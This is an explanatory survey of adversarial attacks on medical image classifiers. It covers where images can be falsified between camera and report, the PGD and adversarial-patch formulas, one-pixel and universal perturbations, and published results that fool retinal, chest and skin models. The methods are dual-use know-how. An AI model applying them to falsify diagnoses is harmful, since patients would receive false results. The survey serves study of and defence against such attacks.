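# Misdetection attacks on automated medical diagnosis: how manipulated images, sensors and models produce false results that look normal

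## How an automated diagnosis is made and where it can be falsified

Hospitals and clinics use software to search medical images for signs of disease. The software computes a number from a photograph or scan and turns that number into a short finding, such as "pneumonia" or "no disease detected". Most current systems use deep learning, in which developers feed a neural network many thousands of images with known diagnoses and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match those diagnoses.

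A misdetection attack is deliberate manipulation that makes an automated diagnostic system give a false result with no visible sign of failure. The system may diagnose a disease in a healthy person or miss one in a sick person. Researchers seldom use the term. Computer scientists mostly write about adversarial attacks, in which someone calculates a change to an input so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to apply that idea to medicine at length. Researchers who edit tumours into or out of scans call this image tampering. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses "false data injection" for false input that reaches a medical device's model while the device is operating. These terms overlap considerably and differ mostly in where the attacker intervenes between the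 patient and the report.

### The three main tasks

Much of the experimental work concerns skin, eyes or lungs. In dermatology, the task is to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in dermoscopic images, which are close-up photographs taken through a lit magnifier. In ophthalmology, it is to find diabetic retinopathy, which is diabetic damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. Researchers usually ask only whether the disease is "referable", meaning severe enough to send the patient to a specialist. Finlayson and colleagues counted grade 2 or worse as referable. For the lungs, the task is to detect pneumonia, an infection that shows as pale patches on a chest X-ray.

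The chest task varies more than the other two. Finlayson and colleagues used pneumothorax (air trapped between lung and chest wall) instead of pneumonia, so results from different chest X-ray papers do not always concern the same disease. They chose their tasks because each had public data and a well-known deep learning success. These reasons also explain why the tasks recur in the literature, but they have little to do with where an attack would do the most harm.

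### From camera to report

Retinal screening is the easiest case to follow because regulators have published how the equipment fits together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system named IDx-DR in 2018, and its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes the process from photograph to result. An operator takes two photographs of each eye. A program on the clinic's computer sends them over a secure internet connection to a server, where the analysis software checks their quality and classifies them. The server sends the result back the same way.

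The process begins when the camera flashes light into the eye and a sensor records what comes back. Anyone who interferes with the light, the lens or the sensor's electronics falsifies the picture before a file exists. All later copies will therefore match, and the clinician will see an ordinary photograph with the right name and date on it.

Next the camera's software writes the sensor readings to a file. The file holds a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and a header with details such as the patient's identity. Hospitals mostly use a standard format called DICOM. An attacker with access to the file could change the pixels or put another person's unaltered image under the patient's name. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the swap is easier to catch. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could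 compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. A slight change to the patient's own image would pass that comparison.

In a hospital, the image file then typically goes to a PACS, the system that stores images and distributes them to screens and analysis software. In a screening clinic, it goes from the local computer to a distant server. Where someone alters the image affects what people can notice. If someone alters the stored copy, the doctor and the software both work from the falsified image, so their agreement doesn't show that it is genuine. If someone alters the image only on its way to the analysis server, the clinic may still have the true photograph on its screen while the report describes a different one. A specialist who looked at the photograph could spot the mismatch, but a primary care nurse with no training in reading retinas probably could not.

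The software on the server first checks whether the image is good enough. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a newer system, AEYE-DS. If the software rejects a photograph, the operator retakes it up to three times. If those attempts also fail, the operator gives eyedrops to widen the pupil and has three more. An image damaged badly enough to fail the check causes a visible disruption, so a misdetection attack has to use images that pass. A false image can pass if it is sharp and well lit, because the check concerns things like focus and exposure.

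The software then preprocesses the picture by cropping it, shrinking it (often to a few hundred pixels a side) and rescaling its brightness. Altering the code or settings at this step would leave the stored photograph untouched, and hardly anyone looks at the shrunken version.

The neural network then turns the grid of numbers into a score. An attacker can corrupt the network itself, through its training data or its weights, or can leave it intact and calculate a change to the image that will make the network score it wrongly. Finlayson and colleagues stress that the second route requires little access, since a person who submits images can steer the output without tampering with the model or the computers that run it.

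The software compares the score with a threshold and issues a finding. The threshold is a single stored number, and changing it would change the result for every patient whose score falls between the old and new values. Each report would still look normal, but a clinic that tracked its number of referrals might notice a drift. It could not detect a single falsified image this way. Finally, an attacker could change the finding after the model has produced it, making the report wrong even though the model worked correctly.

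The result the clinician receives is very short. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, IDx-DR reports either "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" or "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". AEYE-DS gives a yes or a no, with a PDF report.

Hallajiyan and colleagues built their tool, SAMD, around this layout. It treats every component that feeds a model as a possible entry point. They tried it on five devices, including IDx-DR, for which they analysed the camera, the DICOM software and the network. Their main concern is that one company makes the diagnostic software, other companies make the cameras and viewers, and a clinic with no security staff connects them after purchase. The model's maker therefore cannot know at design time what will feed data into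 it. SAMD produces scenarios from public documents and lists of known software flaws, and these are weaker evidence than an attack on a working device.

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, its reviewers judged that the company had adequately addressed data integrity and malware, and the rules for this class of device require a process for managing security flaws. The table of health risks in the FDA's summary lists failures of the algorithm or the software as causes of false results, and operators' poor images as a further risk, but it does not list deliberate falsification as a cause.

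### Scores, thresholds and counts

The trial behind the IDx-DR decision shows how researchers measure accuracy. It enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites and compared the software's answer with the majority verdict of three expert readers, who worked from better photographs. For 819 people both answers were available:

| | Disease present (198 people) | Disease absent (621 people) |
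|---|---|---|
| Software: detected | 173 | 65 |
| Software: not detected | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the system finds, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. A patient who receives a result wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is a different figure. Of the 238 people with a "detected" result, 173 had the disease (73%). Of the 581 with a "not detected" result, 556 did not have it (96%).

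Those last two figures depend on how common the disease is. The IDx-DR trial deliberately recruited some people with poor blood sugar control, and about a quarter of its participants had the disease. In the first AEYE-DS trial, only about one in eight had it. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report slightly better sensitivity and specificity for that trial (93% and 91%), but just 60% of the positive results were correct. So clinics that use these systems already expect many false alarms.

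The threshold sets the trade-off between the two kinds of error. If the makers lowered it, the system would detect some of the 25 patients it missed, but it would also wrongly flag some of the 556 healthy people it had cleared. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, describes a comparison of eight commercial systems on the same 201,438 screening visits in London. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. Both the quality of the models and each company's choice of threshold must account for some of that spread, but the ranges alone are not enough to tell how much each contributes.

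To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all possible pairs of one sick and one healthy person in which the sick person has the higher score, with ties counting half. The IDx-DR trial would give 198 × 621 = 122,958 such pairs. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A well-known 2016 retinopathy model reached 0.991 on one test set, so it ranked about 99 pairs in 100 correctly. An AUROC of 0 would mean that every sick person scored below every healthy one. Ordinary error almost never produces that, but an attacker can do so by pushing each image toward the wrong answer.

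### Why a confidence score carries no history

Many systems print a percentage next to the label, and it is tempting to take a high one as a sign that all is well. The arithmetic gives no ground for this. Write *x* for the grid of pixel values that arrives at the model. The network computes a single number *z* from *x*, and for a yes-or-no question it commonly converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

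*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The score *p* is about 0.95 when *z* is 3 and about 0.05 when *z* is −3. The finding is "detected" when *p* is at or above the threshold. Only *x* varies from patient to patient. The calculation does not use the eye itself or the route by which *x* reached the server, so two identical grids give identical scores even if one came straight from a camera and the other from an attacker's laptop.

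A score of 0.95 means that the image lies well to one side of the boundary the model learned in training. The score can be a rough guide to how often the model is right on images like its training images, but an attacker's image may not resemble them. An attacker who can calculate a change that moves an image across the boundary can often move it further, so that the model gives the false result with high confidence.

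Evidence about origin must come from elsewhere, such as a digital signature added by the camera or a record of who opened the file. The IDx-DR service logs each transaction. Such a log can establish that a clinic submitted an image at a certain time, but not, by itself, that the image accurately showed the patient's eye. Finlayson and colleagues observed in 2019 that American health record systems had no universally shared way to authenticate data or verify that a message had arrived intact.

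### Attack, error, breakdown and theft

Nobody can tell a misdetection attack from an ordinary mistake by the result of a single case. In the IDx-DR trial, the system missed 25 patients without any attack, and a 26th, missed because somebody had altered the photograph, would have looked the same. Ordinary errors occur by chance, but an attacker can deliberately choose the patient and the direction of the error, and can repeat it.

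Automated diagnosis also makes more errors without any tampering in practice than in trials. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital and compared its four-step grading with an eye doctor's examination through widened pupils. Where the software gave a grade, it matched the doctor's in 54.2% of patients, rated the disease as too severe in 41.0% and too mild in 4.8%. Matching one of four grades is harder than giving a correct yes or no, so these figures do not contradict the American trial. They suggest that a falsely raised grade would hardly stand out in such a clinic, though a falsely lowered one would be unusual.

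Equipment failure is usually obvious. In the same study, staff could not obtain a set of images for 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the images of another 228 (26.1%) as impossible to analyse. Cataracts and small pupils were frequent causes. The rejection rate was high partly because the protocol allowed neither eyedrops nor a second try after a rejection; in the American trial, which allowed both, the software rejected about 4%. A rejected image delays the patient, but everyone knows that no diagnosis was made.

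*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on medical AI, uses the usual division in computer security between attacks on confidentiality, which expose records, attacks on availability, which stop a service, and attacks on integrity, which make it give wrong answers. Misdetection is an attack on integrity, whereas data theft is an attack on confidentiality. Copying scans does not change anyone's diagnosis, but an intruder who can write to the archive as well as read it could both steal scans and falsify them.

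Chang and colleagues also consider who would have a motive for an attack. A patient might want a false negative to escape stigma, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. A clinician might want to bill for unnecessary treatment. Insurers have money at stake but seldom have access to the model, so they would need a partner. Finlayson and colleagues emphasize fraud most, and expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for certain diagnoses. They add that specialists often disagree about borderline images, so an attacker who altered only those would be very hard to catch, even on expert review. These arguments are based on incentives and don't show that anyone has acted on them.

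### Who looks at the image

How much a false result matters depends on whether a competent person also examines the image. The FDA had cleared 1,357 AI medical devices by December 5, 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026). By September 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the total at about 1,600, with radiology the largest field. These totals are a poor guide to how much the devices are used, and the devices fit into clinical work in different ways.

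Some diagnostic systems work without a clinician reading the image. The first was IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore. EyeArt and AEYE-DS have since joined it in retinopathy screening, which is an exception to Chang and colleagues' statement that the FDA restricts recently approved AI devices to assisting professionals. These systems are called autonomous, but according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the software decides who needs a specialist and does not give a final diagnosis. At Johns Hopkins primary care sites, a positive or inconclusive result automatically triggers the referral, according to *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026).

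A false positive here leads to an unnecessary visit to an eye doctor, who corrects the error. After a false negative, the patient goes home and isn't due for another screening for a year. The FDA accepted that risk partly because the disease progresses slowly and later screenings may find it. That reasoning applies better to chance errors than to deliberate ones, because whoever falsified one examination may be able to falsify the next.

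Autonomous screening remains rare. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that American providers billed for it 3,440 times among 154,136 records of diabetic eye imaging, or about 2%. The billing code has existed only since January 2021, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*. The study that counted the claims appeared in 2024, so use may have grown since. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, put the two earlier systems at under 0.1% of all American screenings, evidently counting much more broadly. The manufacturer of IDx-DR reports more than 1,000 clinics.

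More often the software acts as a second reader, offering its own finding as a check on the radiologist's interpretation of the X-ray. Good News For The UK (2026) reports in *Government invests £20m to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis* that the British government has set aside £20 million so that every NHS trust in England can use AI on chest X-rays in this way by 2029. A multinational study has already used AI-assisted analysis on nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays and found 209 undiagnosed cancers, according to *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026). To do harm when the software is a second reader, an attacker must either deceive the radiologist too or count on the radiologist to defer to the software.

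Some departments also use software to move suspicious images to the top of the queue, so a falsely low score makes the patient wait longer. In retinal screening, software can remove images from the queue. Scotland adopted automated triage in 2011 and Singapore runs a semi-automated version nationally, though the Retinal Physician review found little routine use in other national programmes. England screens 2.2 million people each year, and the best of the eight systems in the London comparison would spare human graders about 1.7 million sets of photographs. In an earlier English evaluation, graders checked every positive result and a random 10% of the negatives, a rule that would give a falsified negative a one-in-ten chance of being checked by a person.

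## Experiments that alter a single image to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is the altered input in an adversarial attack. In the usual experiment, researchers take an image that a model classifies correctly, change all of its pixels very slightly and run the model again. They set a limit beforehand on the change to any one pixel, called the perturbation budget and written as ε (epsilon). With a small enough budget, the two images look the same to a person, and it isn't obvious why the model's answer should change.

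### Why tiny changes add up

The reason is easiest to see in a model far simpler than a neural network. Suppose it reads a colour image 224 pixels a side. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 inputs, and each runs from 0 to 1. The model multiplies every input *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the products, along with a constant *b*:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

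It then converts the score *z* into a probability of disease the same way a neural network does. Suppose a healthy patient's image scores −2, which gives a probability of 12%, and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.001.

An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.02 can shift it by about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. Changing one input moves the score by only 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, so that every change raises the score. Together, the changes add 150,528 × 0.00002, or about 3.0. This raises the score from −2 to about 1 and the predicted probability of disease from 12% to 73%.

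If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.02, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388, so the score moves by roughly 388 × 0.00002 = 0.008 and the probability stays at 12%. A model can therefore cope well with noisy photographs and still fail against an attacker who changes each input by exactly as much as the noise does.

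*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalized this argument: with *n* inputs and an average weight of size *m*, the score moves by ε × *m* × *n*. The paper showed that even a purely linear model is easy to fool, although others had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Its linear model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under attack. The attack used a budget of 0.25, much larger than 0.02, but the images were tiny and people could still read the digits. Larger images aren't necessarily easier to attack, because a model with more inputs may learn smaller weights.

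Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem in deep networks this explains. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the problem comes from the training data, from which models learn patterns that do predict the right label but are so brittle that a small change can spoil them. A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that this is at least one cause, while *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that it is sufficient but not necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) still described the origins of adversarial examples as an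 open area of research. Attackers can search for changes that shift the output without knowing which explanation is right.

### How projected gradient descent works

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so an attacker can't read it directly from the weights. Instead, the attacker calculates a gradient, a list with one number per input that gives how fast the model's error would grow if that input rose slightly. Developers also calculate gradients during training to adjust the weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

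Goodfellow and colleagues changed every input by the full budget in a single step, in whichever direction the gradient indicated. For a linear model no attack within the budget can do better. In a deep network, though, the gradient changes as the image changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give a rule for each step that amounts to this:

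*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[ *x*ₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*) ) ]

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *x*ₜ₊₁ is the image after the next step, *y* is the correct diagnosis, and θ (theta) is the set of model weights. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from *y*, and ∇ₓ*L* is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every input moves up or down by the same amount, the step size α (alpha). Finally, the projection Π keeps each input within ε of its value in the original image.

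With a budget of 0.02 and a step size of 0.005, an input value that starts at 0.500 and rises at every step reaches 0.520 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.525, but the projection returns it to 0.520. The method has "descent" in its name because the attacker raises the loss by descending on its negative.

A search like this could get stuck at a weak attack when a much stronger one exists nearby. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were all very similar, so a single run probably finds an attack about as strong as any that gradients alone can find. The images were small pictures of digits and everyday objects, not medical scans.

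### How to make a patch that works on any image

PGD calculates a separate change for each image. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers part of an image and forces a chosen classification, and its maker can reuse it on image after image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, looked for the pattern *p* that gives the highest value of

E[ log Pr( *ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) ) ]

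The function *A* rotates and resizes the patch as *t* specifies, then pastes it into image *x* at location *l*. Pr is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, *ŷ*, for the resulting image. E is the average over many random images, locations, rotations and sizes.

A program pastes the current pattern into a batch of training images at random places and angles and runs the model on them. It calculates the gradient for the patch's pixels, changes them slightly to make the chosen label more probable, and repeats the process with new images and placements. A pattern that worked only in one corner or on one background would do badly on average, so the search favours patterns that work almost anywhere. The logarithm makes failures count heavily, because raising the probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

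A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. Brown and colleagues suspect that patches work because a classifier has to choose one label for a scene with several objects, and so learns to label whatever stands out most. They printed a patch designed to produce the label "toaster" and laid it on a table beside a banana. The classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. In digital tests, pasting in a picture of a real toaster was much less effective. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not used to design it, but only when the patch filled a significant fraction of the photograph.

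### Attacks on retinal, chest and skin classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues applied both methods to medical images in April 2018, the month the FDA authorised IDx-DR. They built one classifier for each of three tasks. The retinal photographs came from a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. They merged the contest's training and test images, relabelled them as referable or not, and assigned about 88% of patients to training and 12% to testing.

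The chest task used X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" or "no finding" from the ChestX-Ray14 collection, so its result does not apply to pneumonia. The healthy group excluded any patient who had received both labels at different times. The skin images, of benign moles and melanomas, came from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. About 85% of each set was used for training and 15% for testing.

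Each classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Finlayson and colleagues trained it further on the medical images, including rotated and flipped copies, and made no special effort to optimise the training settings. The classifiers were respectable but not the best of their time. The skin model had an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.91 to 0.94 for the published model it was based on. The retinal model had an AUROC of 0.910. Finlayson and colleagues compare that with 0.936 for the 2016 model they followed, but that model had reached 0.991 on one test set, so the gap may be wider than their comparison suggests.

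Finlayson and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 0.02, the same as in the toy example. In the white-box attack, where the attacker has access to the inner workings of the target model, they calculated the gradients on the target itself. In the black-box attack, where the attacker has no such access, they trained a separate ResNet-50, calculated the changes on that, and fed the altered images to the target in the hope that both models had the same weaknesses. They did the same with patches. The table gives accuracy, AUROC and the model's average confidence in its answers.

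| Input images | Accuracy: retina | chest | skin | AUROC: retina | chest | skin | Confidence: retina | chest | skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.858 | 90.4% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 90.9% | 92.6% | 92.0% |
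| Natural patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% | 0.828 | 0.539 | 0.482 | 80.8% | 95.8% | 85.6% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 97.6% |

With white-box PGD, all three models misclassified every test image, and they were more confident in these wrong answers than in their answers on unaltered images. Finlayson and colleagues had to know the correct label of every image to reverse the ranking completely (an AUROC of 0.000), but someone who wanted to change one patient's result would need to know only the correct label for that patient's image.

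The black-box results vary much more. PGD defeated the retinal model almost completely, but the skin model still classified more than a third of images correctly. Even so, average confidence stayed above 90%, so low scores would not have revealed these attacks. The test also somewhat favored the attacker, who knew the target's network type. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this is realistic in medicine, because nearly all successful published classifiers started from one of a few ImageNet models and developers are likely to disclose which one they used.

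They also expected medical images to be easier targets than, say, road signs, because hospitals take them in standard positions with standard exposure, while an attack on a self-driving car has to work from many angles and in changing light. Experiments give some support to the idea that medical images are vulnerable. According to a summary by Tsai, Lin and Lee in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023), *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found that attacks on medical images were easier to craft, partly because of the nature of the images and partly because of the networks.

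A large patch could mislead a classifier just by hiding the lesion. Finlayson and colleagues set the patch's scale at 0.4. If that refers to the width of the image, a square patch would cover 16% of the picture. As a control, they cut "natural" patches from the real image that the model had classified most confidently as the target diagnosis, and pasted them in at the same scale with random rotation. With these patches, the skin model's AUROC fell to 0.482, about the same as guessing. But the natural patches did not reverse the ranking, whereas the adversarial patches did on all three tasks, so the calculated pattern must be responsible for most of the effect.

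Accuracy is also misleading in the chest result for natural patches. The model classified 92.1% of X-rays correctly even though its AUROC of 0.539 was close to chance. This is possible only if one group, here the healthy one, was much larger than the other, so that a model could score well by labeling nearly every X-ray healthy. The 94.9% accuracy on unaltered X-rays is less impressive for the same reason.

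### What the attacker needs, and who is missing

Finlayson and colleagues attacked research models they had built, not commercial products. A commercial system may use several networks and check an image's quality before classifying it. A change of 0.02 per pixel would probably pass a check for focus and exposure, but a bright patch over a sixth of the retina might not. The researchers did not test this.

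To use PGD, an attacker also has to intercept the specific image file, calculate the change and put the altered version back before the model reads it. Finlayson and colleagues did not test whether the altered images still worked after a hospital's systems had compressed or resized them. A patch avoids much of this difficulty because an attacker can make it in advance. The researchers suggest an attacker could even fix it to a camera lens.

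*Exploring Adversarial Examples* (2018) raised a broader objection a couple of months later, that diagnosing from a single image is simpler than medical practice. Scanners from different makers produce different images, settings vary, radiologists disagree, and one patient may have several conditions at once. These complications could make an attack both harder to carry out and harder to notice, and the experiments don't show which effect is larger.

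No clinician took part either. Finlayson and colleagues call the PGD changes imperceptible based on their own judgement, and did not test whether specialists could spot them. The 0% accuracy was measured on a model working alone, not in a clinic where people also look at the images.

### One-pixel attacks

At the opposite extreme from PGD, an attacker can change a single pixel as much as necessary and leave the rest alone. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) did this in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* with differential evolution, a procedure that needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. Their program started with 400 random candidates, each a position and a colour, and tested each one on the model. It then combined candidates to produce new ones, kept each new one that beat its predecessor, and repeated this up to 100 times.

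The attack changed the label of 68% of images in a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, but that set included images with added blur and bad pixels. On the clean version of the set, under stricter conditions, the rate was between 23% and 35%, depending on the network. On ImageNet photographs, which are much larger, it was 16%.

Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, tried the method on an IBM breast cancer detector that looks for dividing cells in 64-by-64-pixel squares of tissue. They report success in 91% of attempts to hide dividing cells and 84% of attempts to make normal tissue appear to contain them, but both percentages exclude attacks in which the search stopped at the first round. Counting every image, they succeeded on 3,407 of 5,343 (64%) when hiding dividing cells and 173 of 80,725 (0.2%) in the other direction.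 The changed pixel was most often pure yellow, which someone who zoomed in might well notice. Each square is a small piece of a slide, so changing one need not change the diagnosis.

Tsai and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 models that read larger images, 224 pixels a side, and found the opposite pattern. Changing one pixel turned 64% of normal chest X-rays into "pneumonia", but it never turned pneumonia into "normal", and changing three pixels didn't help. In cross-sectional scans of the retina, they changed the label of 62% of normal images but could get at most 3% of diseased ones labeled normal. The pneumonia model misread about a third of healthy X-rays even before the attack, so many healthy images probably lay close to the model's decision boundary.

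Melanoma images changed class in 16% of attempts, almost always to something benign. Tsai and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 95% for a set of chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, but they counted any change in the list of findings as a success, including an extra disease added to a correct one.

A chest doctor the researchers interviewed said he would worry only about attacks that changed a result from disease to normal, because a patient with a false positive would have further tests. He added that doctors look at several images of a patient and at the medical record, so one altered image might make little difference.

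In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), Morshed, Islam and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and warned against comparing their success rates, because the data, models and definitions of success differ. They repeat the 91% figure for the breast cancer detector without mentioning the excluded attempts. Nearly all the evidence comes from convolutional networks, an older design that includes ResNet-50, and they found virtually no standardised tests on vision transformers, a newer design. However, according to *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025), small changes spread over the whole image can be unnoticeable and still make a medical vision transformer represent one image as if it were another.

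## Attacks that carry over to many images and to newer models

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to, so an attacker can reuse it like an adversarial patch instead of running PGD again for each patient. Like a PGD change, it is faint and covers the whole image.

### How to build one pattern for many patients

In the linear toy model, the attacker's best change depended only on the weights, so the same pattern would have raised every patient's score. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, and the attacker has to find a pattern that suits many images at once. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, used a procedure that starts with a blank pattern ρ (rho) and goes through a set of training images in random order. At each image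 *x* that the current pattern does not yet fool, the program makes this update:

ρ ← Π[ ρ + ε · sign( ∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x* + ρ, *y*) ) ]

The symbols are the same as for PGD, except that ε is the size of a single step (0.0024) and Π keeps the whole pattern within a size limit. Steps that help with many images add up, while a step that helps with only one tends to cancel out against the steps for others. The program makes up to 15 passes through the set.

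Once the pattern is built, the attacker can apply it to a new patient's image with one addition per pixel and needs no gradient or copy of the model. Building the pattern requires full access to the target model and a large set of similar images. Hirano and colleagues used the target's own training images. They also worked with images already resized to 299 pixels a side, so a pattern added in the camera would also have to survive the resizing.

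*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced universal perturbations, with showing that the decision boundaries of deep networks have common geometric properties. Roughly, the direction that takes one image across the boundary also takes many others across it.

### What universal patterns did to skin, eye and chest models

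Hirano and colleagues tested 3,015 skin images in seven classes, 540 chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and 3,360 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They call the retinal task "referable diabetic retinopathy", but only one of its four classes, diabetic macular oedema, is a diabetic disease. A system like IDx-DR reads photographs of the retina rather than OCT scans, so the result is only indirect evidence about such systems.

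The researchers trained seven convolutional networks for each task, all starting from ImageNet weights. Average accuracy was 87.3% for skin images, 95.8% for the scans and 98.4% for the X-rays. They limited the pattern's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) to 4% of an average image's for skin and X-rays, and 6% for the scans. Depending on the network, the patterns changed the label of 88% to 95% of skin images, 50% to 73% of scans and 49% to 82% of X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed at most 17%. The rates were mostly similar when the researchers instead capped the change to each pixel, at about 10 brightness levels for skin and X-rays and 15 for the scans. Those caps are two to three times the limit that Finlayson and colleagues used.

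Some of these rates came from networks that gave nearly every scan the same label. Inception V3, for example, labelled at least 90% of the scans in every class as choroidal neovascularisation, an abnormal growth of blood vessels under the retina. With four classes of equal size, giving every scan the same label produces a rate of about 75%. With two, the rate is about 50%, which is what two of the networks scored on X-rays. A clinic would soon notice software that found the same disease in everyone, but an attacker could avoid this by adding the pattern only to chosen patients' scans.

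Targeted patterns, which push images toward one chosen label, are more useful to an attacker. The size limit for these patterns was 2% for skin images and X-rays and 6% for the scans.

| Label the attacker wanted | Images given that label (range over seven networks) | With a random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 90–98% | 61–72% |
| Melanoma | 40–97% | 8–16% |
| Normal retina | 32–85% | 25–26% |
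| Choroidal neovascularisation | 88–99% | 24–25% |
| Normal chest | 95–98% | 50–54% |
| Pneumonia | 92–95% | 47–50% |

These shares include images that already belonged to the chosen class. The number of sick people the software cleared matters more for patients. The "normal chest" pattern made Inception V3 classify 92% of pneumonia cases as normal, and the "mole" pattern made it classify 77% of melanomas as moles.

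Hirano and colleagues then tried adversarial retraining, in which developers train the model further on altered images with the correct labels. They made ten patterns, added one at random to half of the training images, trained for five more rounds, and attacked the new model with a new pattern. They repeated this cycle five times. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. The success rate of targeted attacks on scans and X-rays fell to that of random patterns, and the success rate of attacks meant to make the model label skin images as melanoma fell from about 95% to about 30%.

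Retraining did much less against untargeted patterns. The rate fell from 70% to 13% for the scans but only from 92% to 82% for skin images. For X-rays it fell from 82% to 47%, but only because the model stopped misreading healthy chests. The share of pneumonia cases that the attack made the model call normal rose from 84% to 92%.

### Attacks on a model the attacker cannot inspect

A company that sells diagnostic software seldom publishes its models' weights, so an attacker may have to use a transfer attack, calculating the change to the image on a substitute model, as Finlayson and colleagues did in their black-box attacks. The attack works better the more both models respond to the same patterns, which is more likely if they learned from similar data or started from the same ImageNet weights.

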